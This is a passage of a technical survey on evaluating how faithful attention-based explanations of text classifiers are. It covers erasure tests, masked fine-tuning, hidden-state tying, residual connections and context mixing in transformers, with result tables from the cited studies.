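| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

Attention came closest to the human marks but had the lowest comprehensiveness of the three real methods, so the most plausible explanations of this classifier were the least faithful by that measure. On the natural language inference data, attention's sufficiency (0.583) was worse than a random ranking's (0.487). LIME's good scores should be read with some caution because it finds important words by removing words, much as the test does.

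### Texts with words missing are strange inputs

Deleting a word like "superb" removes evidence, but it also leaves a text unlike those the classifier learned from. Either change can lower the classifier's confidence. *Robust Infidelity* (Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz, 2023) gives an example with a classifier that rates "The beautiful images and solemn words" as positive with a probability of 99.1%. The researchers replaced words with an unknown-word placeholder, in order of importance. Masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability to 71.7%, but masking "The" and "and" as well raised it to 94.8%. When they deleted the words instead, the probability was 88.0% for "The and words" and 94.6% for "words" alone.

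The label never changed, so a measure that depends on a label change gives this explanation the worst possible score, even though the explanation picked out the three words whose removal lowered the model's confidence most. Sufficiency has the opposite problem, because it can give a poor explanation a good score. An explanation that chose only the word "words" would have a sufficiency of 0.991 − 0.946 = 0.045, which looks excellent.

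Crothers and colleagues also compared the internal vectors of masked and unmasked texts in BERT and in RoBERTa, a variant of BERT with an improved training procedure. Masking moved the vectors away from those of ordinary texts, and in SST sentences masking just two words moved them a long way. This suggests that the scores depend on strange inputs but doesn't prove it, because a review that has lost its adjectives should have a different representation anyway. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023) provide the clearest evidence in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*. They raised the comprehensiveness of attention on film reviews from 0.18 to 0.89 by changing how the model responded to texts with words removed, while its predictions and explanations for ordinary texts stayed the same.

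### Retraining after each round of masking

One remedy is to train a new classifier on the masked texts, so that its training data includes masks. Hooker and colleagues introduced this method for images, and Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) adapted it to text in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*. They also corrected a weakness, which is that the new classifier can learn from words the original ignored. For example, if the original classifier ignored "liked" in "The movie is great. I really liked it", a faithful explanation may highlight only "great". After the tester masks "great", the new classifier can do just as well by learning from "liked", which makes the explanation look useless.

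Their version, Recursive ROAR, therefore recomputes the explanation in every round. The tester masks the top 10% of words in all texts, retrains the classifier, asks for a fresh ranking of the remaining words, masks another 10%, and continues until nothing is left. A second series masks random words. If $p(m)$ and $b(m)$ are the performance with a share $m$ of the words masked by the explanation and at random, the summary score is

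$$\mathrm{RACU} = \frac{\int_0^1 \big(b(m) - p(m)\big)\, dm}{\int_0^1 \big(b(m) - b(1)\big)\, dm}$$

which the tester approximates from the 10% steps. A score of 0 means that the explanation found important words no better than chance. A score of 100% would mean that performance fell at once to the level of a fully masked text.

Madsen and colleagues applied this to eight datasets, training the model five times for each setting. The table gives the scores, in per cent, for a bidirectional LSTM with attention on five of these datasets. Integrated gradients, in the last column, adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one.

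| Dataset | Attention | Gradient | Input × gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 66.5 | 57.4 | 33.7 | 11.4 |
| SNLI | 36.5 | 18.7 | −10.7 | −13.9 |
| IMDB | 29.8 | 3.1 | 28.4 | 32.5 |
| SST | 15.7 | 7.6 | 28.0 | 37.8 |
| Anemia | 7.6 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

No method was best in every case, and attention did better than work from 2019 would suggest. Scores depended on the model as well as the task. On IMDB, the plain gradient scored 3.1% with the LSTM and 25.4% with RoBERTa.

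Each round replaces the classifier being explained with a new one, so these scores describe an architecture and a dataset. A fall in performance shows that the masked words carried information a new classifier could have used, not that the original classifier used them. Masking can also reveal the label. If masking removes "bad" only from negative reviews, any review that still contains "bad" is probably positive, and the retrained classifier can learn this. Madsen and colleagues argue that such leakage can make an explanation look less faithful than it is, but never more.

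### Making masks familiar during training

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2024) avoids the retraining by preparing the classifier for masks in advance. In masked fine-tuning, half of each training batch stays intact. For each text in the other half, the developer draws a masking rate between 0 and 100% and masks that share of the words at random. Unlike in masked language modelling, the classifier predicts the label rather than the hidden words. Afterwards, the tester can mask any words in a text and run it through the same model that will be deployed.

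They tested masked fine-tuning with RoBERTa on 16 datasets. Performance on intact texts did not fall, though training needed roughly twice as many passes through the data, and the larger RoBERTa sometimes failed to converge on two synthetic question-answering tasks. The most informative check used texts with every word masked. A sensible classifier should do at least as well on these as one that always picks the most common label. RoBERTa with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than that, so its answers to heavily masked texts were partly arbitrary. With masked fine-tuning, it reached that baseline.

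Random masking in training might not prepare a classifier for the removal of the particular words that an explanation selects. A statistical test checked this for each explanation method by comparing the model's internal vectors for the masked test texts with those for randomly masked validation texts. Only models trained with masked fine-tuning consistently passed. Passing means that the test detected no difference, though there could still be one.

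On SST, the plain gradient then had a RACU of 40.4%, and integrated gradients, ignoring sign, had 45.3%. Leave-one-out, masking words instead of deleting them, reached 171.3% when it kept the sign of the effect. Scores can exceed 100% because masking only the words that support the right label can make the classifier choose the wrong one, which is worse than having no words at all. A search for the most damaging masking order scored highest, at 187.3%, as expected, since it optimizes the quantity being measured.

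The paper also claims that masked fine-tuning makes explanations more faithful, but the evidence is thin. Its ablation compares the accuracy of masked and ordinary fine-tuning, not their faithfulness. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar explain that they could not compare faithfulness because masked texts are out of distribution for an ordinary classifier, which would make its scores invalid. They compare their results with Recursive ROAR instead, where the gradient scored 26.1% on SST, but that was a different procedure applied to different models. Masked fine-tuning probably makes faithfulness measurable, but it is unknown whether it also improves faithfulness. They also did not test a recurrent classifier trained from scratch, which would not have been pretrained on masked text as RoBERTa was.

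### Comparing two classifiers

Checking whether a regularizer worked means comparing two models, and erasure scores are least reliable for comparing models. Crothers and colleagues measured fidelity for pairs of classifiers trained on the same data. Fidelity is 1 minus the average fraction of words masked when the label flips. They ranked the words with integrated gradients throughout. All figures are percentages.

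| Dataset | F1, BERT | F1, RoBERTa | Fidelity, BERT | Fidelity, RoBERTa | Never flipped, BERT | Never flipped, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 91.0 | 92.0 | 49.1 | 45.5 | 35.0 | 35.5 |
| Wikipedia toxic comments | 90.3 | 90.7 | 30.4 | 11.8 | 9.0 | 86.0 |
| Civil Comments | 83.6 | 83.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 | 88.0 | 94.0 |
| Climate change tweets | 65.0 | 74.6 | 67.8 | 72.2 | 5.5 | 14.0 |

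On the Wikipedia comments, BERT and RoBERTa classify equally well, but BERT's fidelity is more than twice RoBERTa's. About 91% of these comments are harmless, and deleting words from a harmless comment doesn't turn it into an insult. A model that correctly keeps predicting "not toxic" after words are deleted therefore gets a poor fidelity score.

In the same paper, Crothers and colleagues retrained the classifiers on texts that an attacker had altered to fool them, in order to make them more robust. BERT's fidelity on unaltered Civil Comments rose from 10.3% to between 32.1% and 80.5%, depending on the attack, but it hardly changed on SST-2. This matters for regularizers because a change in training can produce a large gain on an erasure measure even when it wasn't meant to improve the explanations.

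The scores are more useful for comparing rankings within one classifier, because the classifier responds to missing words in the same way whichever ranking is tested, and removing random words measures how strong that response is in general. The response can differ between classifiers. Suppose a base model has a comprehensiveness of 0.30 for attention and 0.05 for random words, while the regularized model has 0.45 and 0.25. The raw score for attention has risen, but its advantage over random words has shrunk from 0.25 to 0.20. Comprehensiveness also can never exceed $p(x)$, so a regularizer that makes the classifier less confident lowers the maximum possible score.

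Sufficiency is also difficult to interpret. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) fine-tuned four transformers of similar size on six datasets and calculated the sufficiency of rationales that people had marked. The values were positive overall for BERT, which means the rationales left out something it used. For ModernBERT, a newer model of the same kind, they were negative overall because it was more confident without the rest of the text. Deleting the other words and masking them gave similar results, but both kinds of input may still have been unusual for the models.

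Kamp and colleagues expected low sufficiency values to mark informative rationales and to go with correct predictions. For BERT and GPT-Neo, however, texts with the highest values were classified correctly more often than texts with the lowest. The pattern was weak for Pythia and nearly absent for ModernBERT. Kamp and colleagues conclude that sufficiency captures the influence of the words around the rationale, and propose calling it "contextual impact". Part of their result may be arithmetic, because they used the probability of the correct label, and $p(x) - p(r)$ can be large only if $p(x)$ is large, in which case the classifier is usually right. Their reinterpretation still holds, because a sufficiency near zero means only that the other words made no net difference. A classifier that labels almost any fragment positive will produce that result for any rationale.

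### Agreement between attributions

Some papers don't remove words. They report that their training method raised the rank correlation between attention and another attribution, following Jain and Wallace's use of Kendall's τ. In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) checked whether the other attributions are a suitable standard for judging attention. They compared attention with five of them on five datasets, using a bidirectional LSTM and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

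In DistilBERT, the attributions barely agreed with one another. On IMDB, LIME and integrated gradients had a τ of 0.11. Even two approximations of the same method, SHAP, reached only 0.11. Attention, combined across layers, correlated with the five attribution methods at between 0.13 and 0.25, which is no worse than those methods correlated with one another. τ can also be low when explanations are broadly similar. In one SST sentence, nearly all the methods highlighted "technically", but the average τ was 0.01 because τ weights the order of unimportant words as heavily as the order of important ones. As Wiegreffe and Pinter argued, there may also be no single correct explanation for the methods to agree with.

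Jain and Wallace's evidence is stronger for the LSTM on single texts. On IMDB, LIME and integrated gradients had a correlation of 0.65, while attention's correlations with the five methods were between 0.20 and 0.25, so attention was the outlier. But two rankings can agree because both are wrong in the same way, so a higher correlation after regularization is weak evidence of faithfulness. Neely and colleagues recommend other diagnostic tests, along with having people check whether explanations fit their intuition, which would measure plausibility.

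### Agreement and validity

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* gives two conditions that sort out much of this. Agreement means that the attribution predicts the effect of a change before anyone makes it. If $\widehat{\Delta\ell}$ is the change in the output logit that the scores imply and $\Delta\ell$ is the change that actually follows, agreement within a tolerance $\xi$ requires

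$$|\Delta\ell - \widehat{\Delta\ell}| \le \xi$$

A word-removal test is valid when training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. Ordinary training doesn't prepare a classifier for masked text, but masked fine-tuning is designed to do so. The paper cites masked fine-tuning as a precedent and extends the idea to pretraining. Andreas Madsen worked on both the method and the paper.

Agreement is stricter than the four erasure measures because it compares the effect of removing words with a forecast, while they only reward a large effect. In the invented example, masking "superb" alone lowers the logit by about 1.3, and masking "moving" alone lowers it by 0.8. Leave-one-out scores equal these drops, so they agree perfectly for single words. Their sum forecasts a drop of 2.1 for masking both words, but the actual drop is 2.6 because each word partly compensates when the other is masked.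 Whether the explanation is faithful depends on $\xi$ and on whether it is supposed to cover changes to pairs of words.

An attention weight of 0.4 on "superb" doesn't imply any particular change in the logit when that word is removed. Without a rule for converting weights into predicted logit changes, we can test attention only as a ranking of words by importance.

### A protocol for a base and a regularized model

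The following steps combine the safeguards above for a developer who can train both models.

1. Train both classifiers with the same masked fine-tuning scheme, from at least five random starting points each. Train another pair without masking and compare accuracy on intact texts, since masking may itself act as a regularizer and hide part of the effect under study.
2. Mask every word and check that each classifier does at least as well as always choosing the commonest label. If one does not, disregard its scores at high masking rates.
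3. Fix the rankings before looking at any results: attention, a gradient method, leave-one-out, and several random orders. Fix the rationale sizes too, for example the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of words.
4. Mask words in place instead of deleting them, and calculate all four measures for every ranking. Report them separately for each predicted label, along with the average confidence and the share of texts whose label never flips.
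5. Within each classifier, work out how far attention beats the random orders. Compare these margins between the two classifiers, not the raw scores, and check that the difference is larger than the variation between training runs.
6. Do the same for leave-one-out. If its margin grows as much as attention's, the regularizer has probably made the classifier more sensitive to missing words without making attention a better guide to them.
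7. Run the attention replacement test on the same models, and count the regularizer a success only if the erasure margins improve too.

A developer who can't retrain the classifier can still rank its explanations against each other and against random orders. This is safest with long texts and a small share of masked words, because a few gaps disturb a long review less than two gaps disturb a short sentence.

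## Residual connections and tying hidden states to word embeddings

The simplest way to stop a hidden state from losing information about its word is to put the word's embedding back into it. Tutek and Šnajder tried concatenating the embedding and adding it, and compared both with a penalty that pulls each hidden state towards its word's embedding. All three methods are meant to preserve more information about the word, but in their experiments only the penalty also reliably reduced the information leaking in from neighbouring words.

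### Putting the embedding back

Let $\mathrm{enc}_t$ be the vector that the encoder produces at position $t$. Concatenation places this vector and the embedding end to end, and a residual connection adds them:

$$h_t^{\text{cat}} = [\mathrm{enc}_t \,;\, e_t], \qquad h_t^{\text{res}} = \mathrm{enc}_t + e_t$$

Concatenation works with vectors of any length, but it makes the hidden state longer, so the attention and final layers need more parameters. Addition requires the hidden state and the word embedding to have the same length. Tutek and Šnajder used embeddings with 300 dimensions, so their LSTM needed 150 in each direction instead of the 128 used in earlier studies. They gave the base model the same size to keep the comparison fair.

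When the final layer is linear, the per-word logits show what the two methods leave unsolved. With concatenation, the final layer's parameters split into a part $W_1$ for the encoder's output and a part $W_2$ for the embedding:

$$z_t^{\text{cat}} = W_1\, \mathrm{enc}_t + W_2\, e_t + b, \qquad z_t^{\text{res}} = W\, \mathrm{enc}_t + W e_t + b$$

Each logit now has a term that depends only on the word. But the encoder's term remains and may still carry information about the label from the rest of the text, and the classification loss doesn't favor either term. With concatenation, training can shrink $W_2$ to almost zero. With a residual connection, the same $W$ multiplies both vectors, so training can't shrink the weights on just one of them, but the encoder can learn to output a vector that partly cancels the embedding.

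### Penalizing the distance

Hidden-state tying leaves the architecture alone and adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_2^2$$

The developer sets the strength $\delta$, and the two vectors must again have the same length. Tutek kept the embeddings frozen during training. Otherwise, the network could lower the penalty by moving the embeddings towards the hidden states instead of the reverse.

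The gradient of this penalty at position $t$ is $\frac{2\delta}{T}(h_t - e_t)$. Training therefore pulls the hidden state straight back towards the embedding, and pulls harder the further it has drifted. The classification loss pulls on the same hidden state with the gradient

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}}{\partial h_t} = (\hat y - y)\, \alpha_t \left[ W^\top + (z_t - \bar z)\, \frac{\partial a_t}{\partial h_t} \right]$$

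where $y$ is the true label, $a_t$ is the attention score and $\bar z = \sum_j \alpha_j z_j$ is the output logit. The attention weight $\alpha_t$ multiplies the whole expression. At a word like "the", with a weight of perhaps 0.001, the classification loss hardly pulls at all, so the penalty wins and the hidden state returns to the embedding of "the". At "superb", with a weight of 0.6, the classification loss can hold the hidden state away from the embedding if context helps, for instance when the word before it is "not". (In a real network the positions share the encoder's parameters, so training can't move each hidden state independently, and the balance is only approximate.)

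This pull also works against leakage. The frozen embedding of "the" is the same in positive and negative reviews. If the hidden state equals that embedding, the logit at "the" is also the same in both, so it can't contain the verdict. Suppose "the" alone gives the positive label a probability of 0.6. It then gives the predicted label a probability of 0.6 in positive reviews and 0.4 in negative ones, an average of 0.5 over equal numbers of each.

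Leaking is still possible, but it now increases the loss. To shift the logit at one position by $\Delta$, the encoder has to move the hidden state by at least $|\Delta| / \lVert W \rVert$, which adds about $\frac{\delta}{T}\Delta^2 / \lVert W \rVert^2$ to the loss if the state started at its embedding. Training can reduce this penalty by making $W$ larger, so a developer who uses tying should still look at the per-word logits.

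In his thesis, Tutek also tried other measures of distance, by analogy with penalties from regression analysis:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}}^{(p)} = \frac{\delta}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert h_t - e_t \rVert_p^p, \qquad p \in \{1, 2\}$$

With $p = 2$ this is the squared distance above. With $p = 1$ it is the sum of absolute differences (the L1 penalty), and elastic tying mixes the two. The gradient of the squared penalty is small when the difference is small, so every number in the vector can move a little from its embedding value. The gradient of the L1 penalty has the same size at any nonzero difference. If the hidden states could move freely, each number would therefore stay exactly at its embedding value until the classification gradient on it exceeded $\delta/T$, and only a few numbers would carry context. In practice the choice seems to matter little, since all three versions gave similar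 results when Tutek measured how much attention fell on words from a sentiment lexicon.

### What the three methods did

Tutek and Šnajder tested the methods on a single-layer bidirectional LSTM with additive or dot-product attention, averaging five training runs. They tried several strengths of tying and reported the best. For the models with additive attention, the table gives the fall in F1, in percentage points, when they replaced the learned attention weights. They left out the results for the residual connection, which they describe as consistently comparable to concatenation.

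| Dataset | Base, equal weights | Concatenation, equal weights | Tying, equal weights | Base, shuffled | Concatenation, shuffled | Tying, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.8 | 1.9 | 7.0 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 |
| AG News | 2.3 | 1.5 | 3.3 | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 9.8 | 25.0 | 39.7 | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 |
| IMDB | 10.0 | 10.2 | 56.2 | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 |
| Anemia | 21.6 | 19.3 | 31.4 | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 |

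On four of the five datasets, concatenation left the classifier's sensitivity to its attention weights about the same or slightly lower. Tying increased the sensitivity on all five, and lowered F1 with the learned weights by at most 1.7 points across both kinds of attention.

The other two measures suggest why. The next table compares the base model, the residual connection and tying, again with additive attention. The mutual information estimates are for the 1,000 most frequent words.

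| Dataset | Mutual information, base | Mutual information, residual | Mutual information, tying | Per-word probability, base | Per-word probability, residual | Per-word probability, tying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 2.32 | 5.06 | 4.87 | 0.712 | 0.685 | 0.586 |
| AG News | 1.94 | 5.47 | 4.08 | 0.887 | 0.822 | 0.615 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 1.57 | 4.35 | 3.99 | 0.811 | 0.551 | 0.577 |
| IMDB | 2.46 | 5.00 | 5.19 | 0.625 | 0.609 | 0.533 |
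| Anemia | 3.71 | 5.25 | 4.24 | 0.568 | 0.547 | 0.531 |

On SST, the residual connection more than doubled the mutual information, to slightly more than tying achieved, but the mean per-word probability fell only from 0.712 to 0.685. The contrast was sharper on AG News, where the residual connection raised the mutual information to the highest value in the table, yet the average hidden state by itself still gave the predicted label a probability of 0.822. With dot-product attention, the residual connection even raised the per-word probability on four of the five datasets, for example from 0.687 to 0.755 on 20 Newsgroups.

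### Keeping the word is not the same as removing the context

The leaky classifier from the earlier example shows the difference. Its logits for "a superb film" were 2.0, 2.4 and 2.1. Suppose a residual connection adds −0.1, 0.9 and 0.0 from the three embeddings, making the logits 1.9, 3.3 and 2.1. Each hidden state may now reveal which word it belongs to, so the mutual information goes up. But the logit for "a" alone still gives a positive prediction with a probability of 0.87, because it includes the 2.0 that leaked in from "superb".

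Adding the embedding back to the hidden state fixes vertical information blockage but not lateral information leakage. Mutual information reflects only the blockage, because extra content in the hidden state doesn't lower it as long as the word remains recognizable. High mutual information alone therefore doesn't justify reading a weight on a hidden state as a weight on a word.

The 20 Newsgroups results with additive attention don't fit this pattern. The residual connection lowered the per-word probability to 0.551, below the 0.577 with tying, and concatenation more than doubled the fall in F1. Tutek and Šnajder don't explain this. Perhaps the embeddings of a few hockey and baseball words were so useful that the classifier relied less on the encoder's output. The opposite result with dot-product attention on the same data suggests that whether a classifier with a residual connection learns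 to do this depends on how training happens to go.

Deeper networks make leakage worse, according to a preliminary experiment in the same paper. With equal attention weights, the base model's score on IMDB fell by 10.0 points with one LSTM layer, 3.1 with two and 1.2 with three. With tying, it fell by 56.2, 51.2 and 7.6 points, so the advantage of tying was much smaller with three layers. Tutek and Šnajder advise caution because they reused the settings that had worked best for a single layer. Tutek's thesis tests plain recurrent networks, GRUs (a simpler gated network) and LSTMs, each with one to three layers. The LSTMs and GRUs stayed insensitive to their attention weights with concatenation, while the plain recurrent networks leaked less to begin with.

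### Two reasons to discount the scores

Higher mutual information is weak evidence in tying's favour because the penalty optimizes nearly the same thing, so the score mainly confirms that the penalty worked as designed. If every hidden state equalled its embedding, the clustering algorithm would receive two identical sets of vectors, and the estimate would be near its maximum. On IMDB, tying even beat the residual connection, whose score Tutek and Šnajder had regarded as close to the best realistically obtainable. The thesis reports that tying raised mutual information consistently and with very little variation between runs, which is expected when training increases a quantity almost directly.

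The per-word probability is more informative, since the penalty doesn't involve the label or the final layer. But none of these experiments removed words from the text, so they don't show whether the tied classifier's heat map marks the words that determine its predictions. There is some reason to expect tying to improve the heat map, because the encoder incurs a penalty for copying the sentiment of "superb" to "film" but not for leaving it at "superb", whose embedding already contains it. An erasure test would show whether the heat map does improve.

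The very large falls in F1 also need careful interpretation. With dot-product attention on Anemia, equal weights reduced the tied classifier's F1 from 91.0 to 0. This is an average over five runs, so none of the five classifiers correctly identified any positive texts. Part of this fall may be a threshold effect, though this is inferred from the averages and Tutek and Šnajder do not report it. With equal weights, the filler words determine the label in texts this long. Tying makes the filler words' logits nearly the same across texts, so the outputs are similar, and a slight shared bias towards the negative label is enough to put every text on the negative side of the threshold.

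The IMDB result may have the same cause. A fall of 56.2 points leaves the tied classifier with an F1 of 30.9, whereas random labels would give about 50 on evenly split data. At least some of the five runs must therefore have predicted "negative" more often than "positive". The classifier is useless with equal attention weights, so the fall does show that it depends on its attention. But labelling every review positive, which is just as useless, would have lowered F1 by only about 20 points, so the size of the fall is a poor basis for ranking methods.

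The Brier score has no such threshold. In their 2022 article, Tutek and Šnajder report that, under altered attention, tying changed F1 by an average of −0.14 and the Brier score by +0.07 across datasets and types of recurrent network. A classifier that always predicted a probability of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25, so 0.07 is a substantial effect, though less dramatic than the falls in F1 suggest.

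### Residual connections in transformers

Transformers already have residual connections in every layer. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, write the attention part of a BERT layer as

$$\tilde x_i = \mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{ATTN}(x_i, X) + x_i\big)$$

where $x_i$ is the vector that enters the layer at position $i$, $X$ stands for the vectors at all positions, $\mathrm{ATTN}$ mixes them, and $\mathrm{LN}$ (layer normalization) rescales the result. The term $x_i$ is the residual connection. In the first layer it consists of the input embedding. In later layers it is the output of the layer below, which already contains context. *Do Value Vectors in Deep Layers Need Context from the Residual Stream?* (2026) draws the same distinction between the initial embedding, which carries no context,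 and the running sum that the layers pass along, which accumulates it. A transformer's residual connections therefore preserve leaked context along with the word.

To find out how much each attention block mixes, Kobayashi and colleagues split its output exactly into a part that comes from the same position and a part that comes from all the others. They define the context-mixing ratio as

$$r_i = \frac{\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert}{\lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow \text{context}} \rVert + \lVert \tilde x_{i \leftarrow i} \rVert}$$

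In BERT-base, an average of 18.8% of each output came from other positions when the residual connection and layer normalization were included, whereas the attention weights alone would give 97.1%. For RoBERTa-base, the average with both included was 16.2%. Attention adds a vector much smaller than the one the residual connection passes through, and layer normalization shrinks the added part further. The ratio ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% in BERT-base. It was higher in models with fewer layers (37% in BERT-tiny, 15% in BERT-large) and, in BERT-base, for common words than for rare ones. The outputs for words like "the" and "of" therefore contain the most context, which is a further reason to distrust a heat map that highlights those words.

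These ratios describe a single block, and small amounts of mixing add up across layers. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) objects that Kobayashi and colleagues count everything the residual connection carries as preserved, although earlier layers have already mixed it. As a rough calculation, if each of BERT-base's 12 layers kept 81.2% from its own position and the shares simply multiplied, about 8% of the final vector would come from the original word. Kobayashi and colleagues also left out the feed-forward network in each layer, which processes every position separately. *Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (2023) extended their method to this network and found that it also affects how much context a vector expresses.

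*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* proposes a different measure, Value Zeroing, which covers the entire layer. It blanks out what one word contributes to the mixing, keeps the attention weights unchanged, and records how far another word's output vector moves. The study compared this measure with Kobayashi and colleagues' method on BERT, which had to fill in a masked word that agrees grammatically with another word in the sentence. Combined across layers, Value Zeroing scores had a rank correlation of 0.31 with the effect of blanking out words in a fine-tuned model, compared with −0.17 for scores from Kobayashi and colleagues' method. A correlation of 0.31 is modest, but the comparison favours measures that cover the whole layer.

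### Recoverable words in mixed vectors

*On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) examined retention and mixing in BERT, using 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset. To test retention, the study trained a linear map from hidden states back to input embeddings and checked whether the nearest embedding in the same text belonged to the right word. It did for 93% of words in the last layer. To measure mixing, the study used gradients to estimate how much each input word contributes to each hidden state. The median contribution of a position's own word was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word contributed more than the position's own word in 30% of cases.

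The 10.7% is close to the rough 8% above, but the agreement is partly luck. Kobayashi and colleagues add up the context vectors before measuring their size, so opposing contributions cancel, while the gradient method measures the size of each word's contribution separately and then adds the sizes. The two methods already give very different results after a single layer. By either method, the vectors were made up mostly of other words' information, yet nearly all the words could be recovered from them, as in the LSTM with a residual connection.

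The linear map also shows that a hidden state can keep a word's information without staying close to its embedding. Without the map, looking up the nearest embedding worked well only up to about the fourth layer. BERT's later layers still had the information, but in changed coordinates. Hidden-state tying penalizes this change as well as the loss of information. If a developer added tying to the last layer of a pretrained BERT, training would probably have to undo some of what BERT learned in pretraining. An LSTM trained from scratch doesn't have this problem.

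Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that in transformers that read from left to right, different texts almost surely lead to different hidden states at the last position. They found no two identical hidden states in about 5 billion comparisons between 100,000 texts. A single hidden state thus identifies its own word and everything before it. Their theorem doesn't cover BERT, but it shows that a hidden state can retain all the information about its own word even when that information is completely mixed with information from other words, so one can conclude little from merely finding a word's information in its hidden state.

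Two hidden states can differ and still be too similar for the rest of the network to use the difference. *TIDE* (Jaiswal, Hannah and colleagues, 2026) compared the hidden states of word pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" in otherwise identical sentences. In a billion-parameter language model, the two states stayed very close through most layers. The paper describes the erased distinction as permanently lost. That is too strong given Nikolaou and colleagues' theorem, but a later layer would have to amplify tiny differences to recover the distinction. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that word identity is harder to recover in the middle layers.

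Jaiswal and colleagues address this by adding a separate residual connection from the word to each layer. The model looks up several extra context-independent vectors for each word, and each layer adds a weighted mixture of them to the hidden state. Jaiswal and colleagues report better prediction of both common and rare words. But the hidden state also keeps its existing contents, so by the same algebra as for the LSTM, the addition restores information about the word without removing the context.

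A residual connection also allows context to partly cancel the word embedding. *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted* (2026) found that in GPT-2 Medium, the embedding's part of the running sum keeps a length of about 3.1, while the contextual part grows from 6.3 in the early layers to 9.7 in the late layers. The two parts point in partly opposite directions, with a cosine of about −0.35, which the paper interprets as a sign that context overwrites the word.

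*Mitigating Over-smoothing in Transformers via Regularized Nonlocal Functionals* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2023) proposes the closest counterpart to tying. Over-smoothing means that the vectors at different positions in a deep transformer become alike, much as the hidden states of a leaky LSTM all come to encode the same prediction. Nguyen and Nguyen penalize the distance between the outputs of self-attention and the input tokens, and derive a modified transformer from that penalty. This transformer reduced over-smoothing in image classification, image segmentation and language modelling. They wanted to make models more capable, not to improve explanations, so their results don't show whether the modified transformer's attention weights are more faithful.

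## Masked language modelling as an auxiliary loss

Hidden-state tying pulls every hidden state towards its word's embedding. Tutek and Šnajder's other regularizer, masked language modelling, works less directly, by also training the encoder to predict words that are masked in its input. BERT's developers used this task to pretrain their model. In Tutek and Šnajder's experiments, masked language modelling usually made recurrent classifiers more sensitive to their attention weights, but it failed in several cases where tying succeeded.

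### One training step

Each training text goes through the encoder twice. The first pass uses the intact text and produces the hidden states, the attention weights, the predicted label and the classification loss, just as in the base model. For the second pass, the developer picks 15% of the positions at random and alters the words there. Tutek and Šnajder follow the recipe of *BERT* (2018), which replaces 80% of the chosen words with a mask token and 10% with a random word, and leaves the other 10% as they were. The altered text $\hat x$ then goes through the same embeddings and the same encoder:

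$$\hat h_1, \dots, \hat h_T = \mathrm{enc}\big(\mathrm{emb}(\hat x_1), \dots, \mathrm{emb}(\hat x_T)\big)$$

At each chosen position, an output layer scores every word $v$ in the vocabulary by the dot product of its embedding $e_v$ with the hidden state, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If $M$ is the set of chosen positions, the loss is large when the original words get low probabilities:

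$$\hat p_t(v) = \frac{\exp(e_v^\top \hat h_t)}{\sum_u \exp(e_u^\top \hat h_t)}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}} = -\sum_{t \in M} \log \hat p_t(x_t)$$

Training minimises the weighted sum of the two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \eta\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}$$

Given "a superb film", the first pass might have to predict the label "positive", and the second would have to predict "superb" from "a [MASK] film". Only the first pass uses the attention layer, so the word-prediction loss never acts directly on the hidden states that the attention weights multiply. It can change them only by changing the encoder that both passes share.

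The weight $\eta$ matters because guessing words is much harder than guessing labels. A blind guess among 20,000 words has a loss of $\log 20{,}000 \approx 9.9$, compared with 0.69 for one between two labels. Tutek and Šnajder tried values of $\eta$ from 0.1 to 5 and adjusted it to the average length of the texts, since longer texts contain more masked words.

### Why the output layer reuses frozen embeddings

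The output layer in these equations reuses the input embedding matrix and has no parameters of its own. This is called shared-weight decoding or weight tying, and it is unrelated to hidden-state tying. Tutek and Šnajder also kept the matrix frozen because they worried that the model might otherwise learn to predict words without retaining information from its input.

A separate output layer would allow the encoder to represent words in a private code. The hidden state for a missing "superb" could point in any direction, provided the output layer learned to translate that direction into "superb". Sharing alone isn't enough because, as with tying, training could move the embeddings instead. With a shared and frozen matrix, only the encoder can adapt. The gradient at a chosen position is

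$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{MLM}}}{\partial \hat h_t} = \sum_v \hat p_t(v)\, e_v - e_{x_t}$$

so training moves the hidden state towards the embedding of the correct word and away from the average embedding of the words the model currently expects.

Tutek describes the result as a nearest-neighbour search over the embeddings, with closeness measured by the dot product. This is a looser requirement than tying. Once the correct word has a probability near 1, the gradient is near zero, even if the hidden state is still far from the embedding. The encoder can also add other content to the hidden state with little effect on the loss, as long as the correct word still scores well above the other words. A classifier can predict a label from a small amount of this content, because its final layer can multiply it by large weights.

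### Where the idea came from

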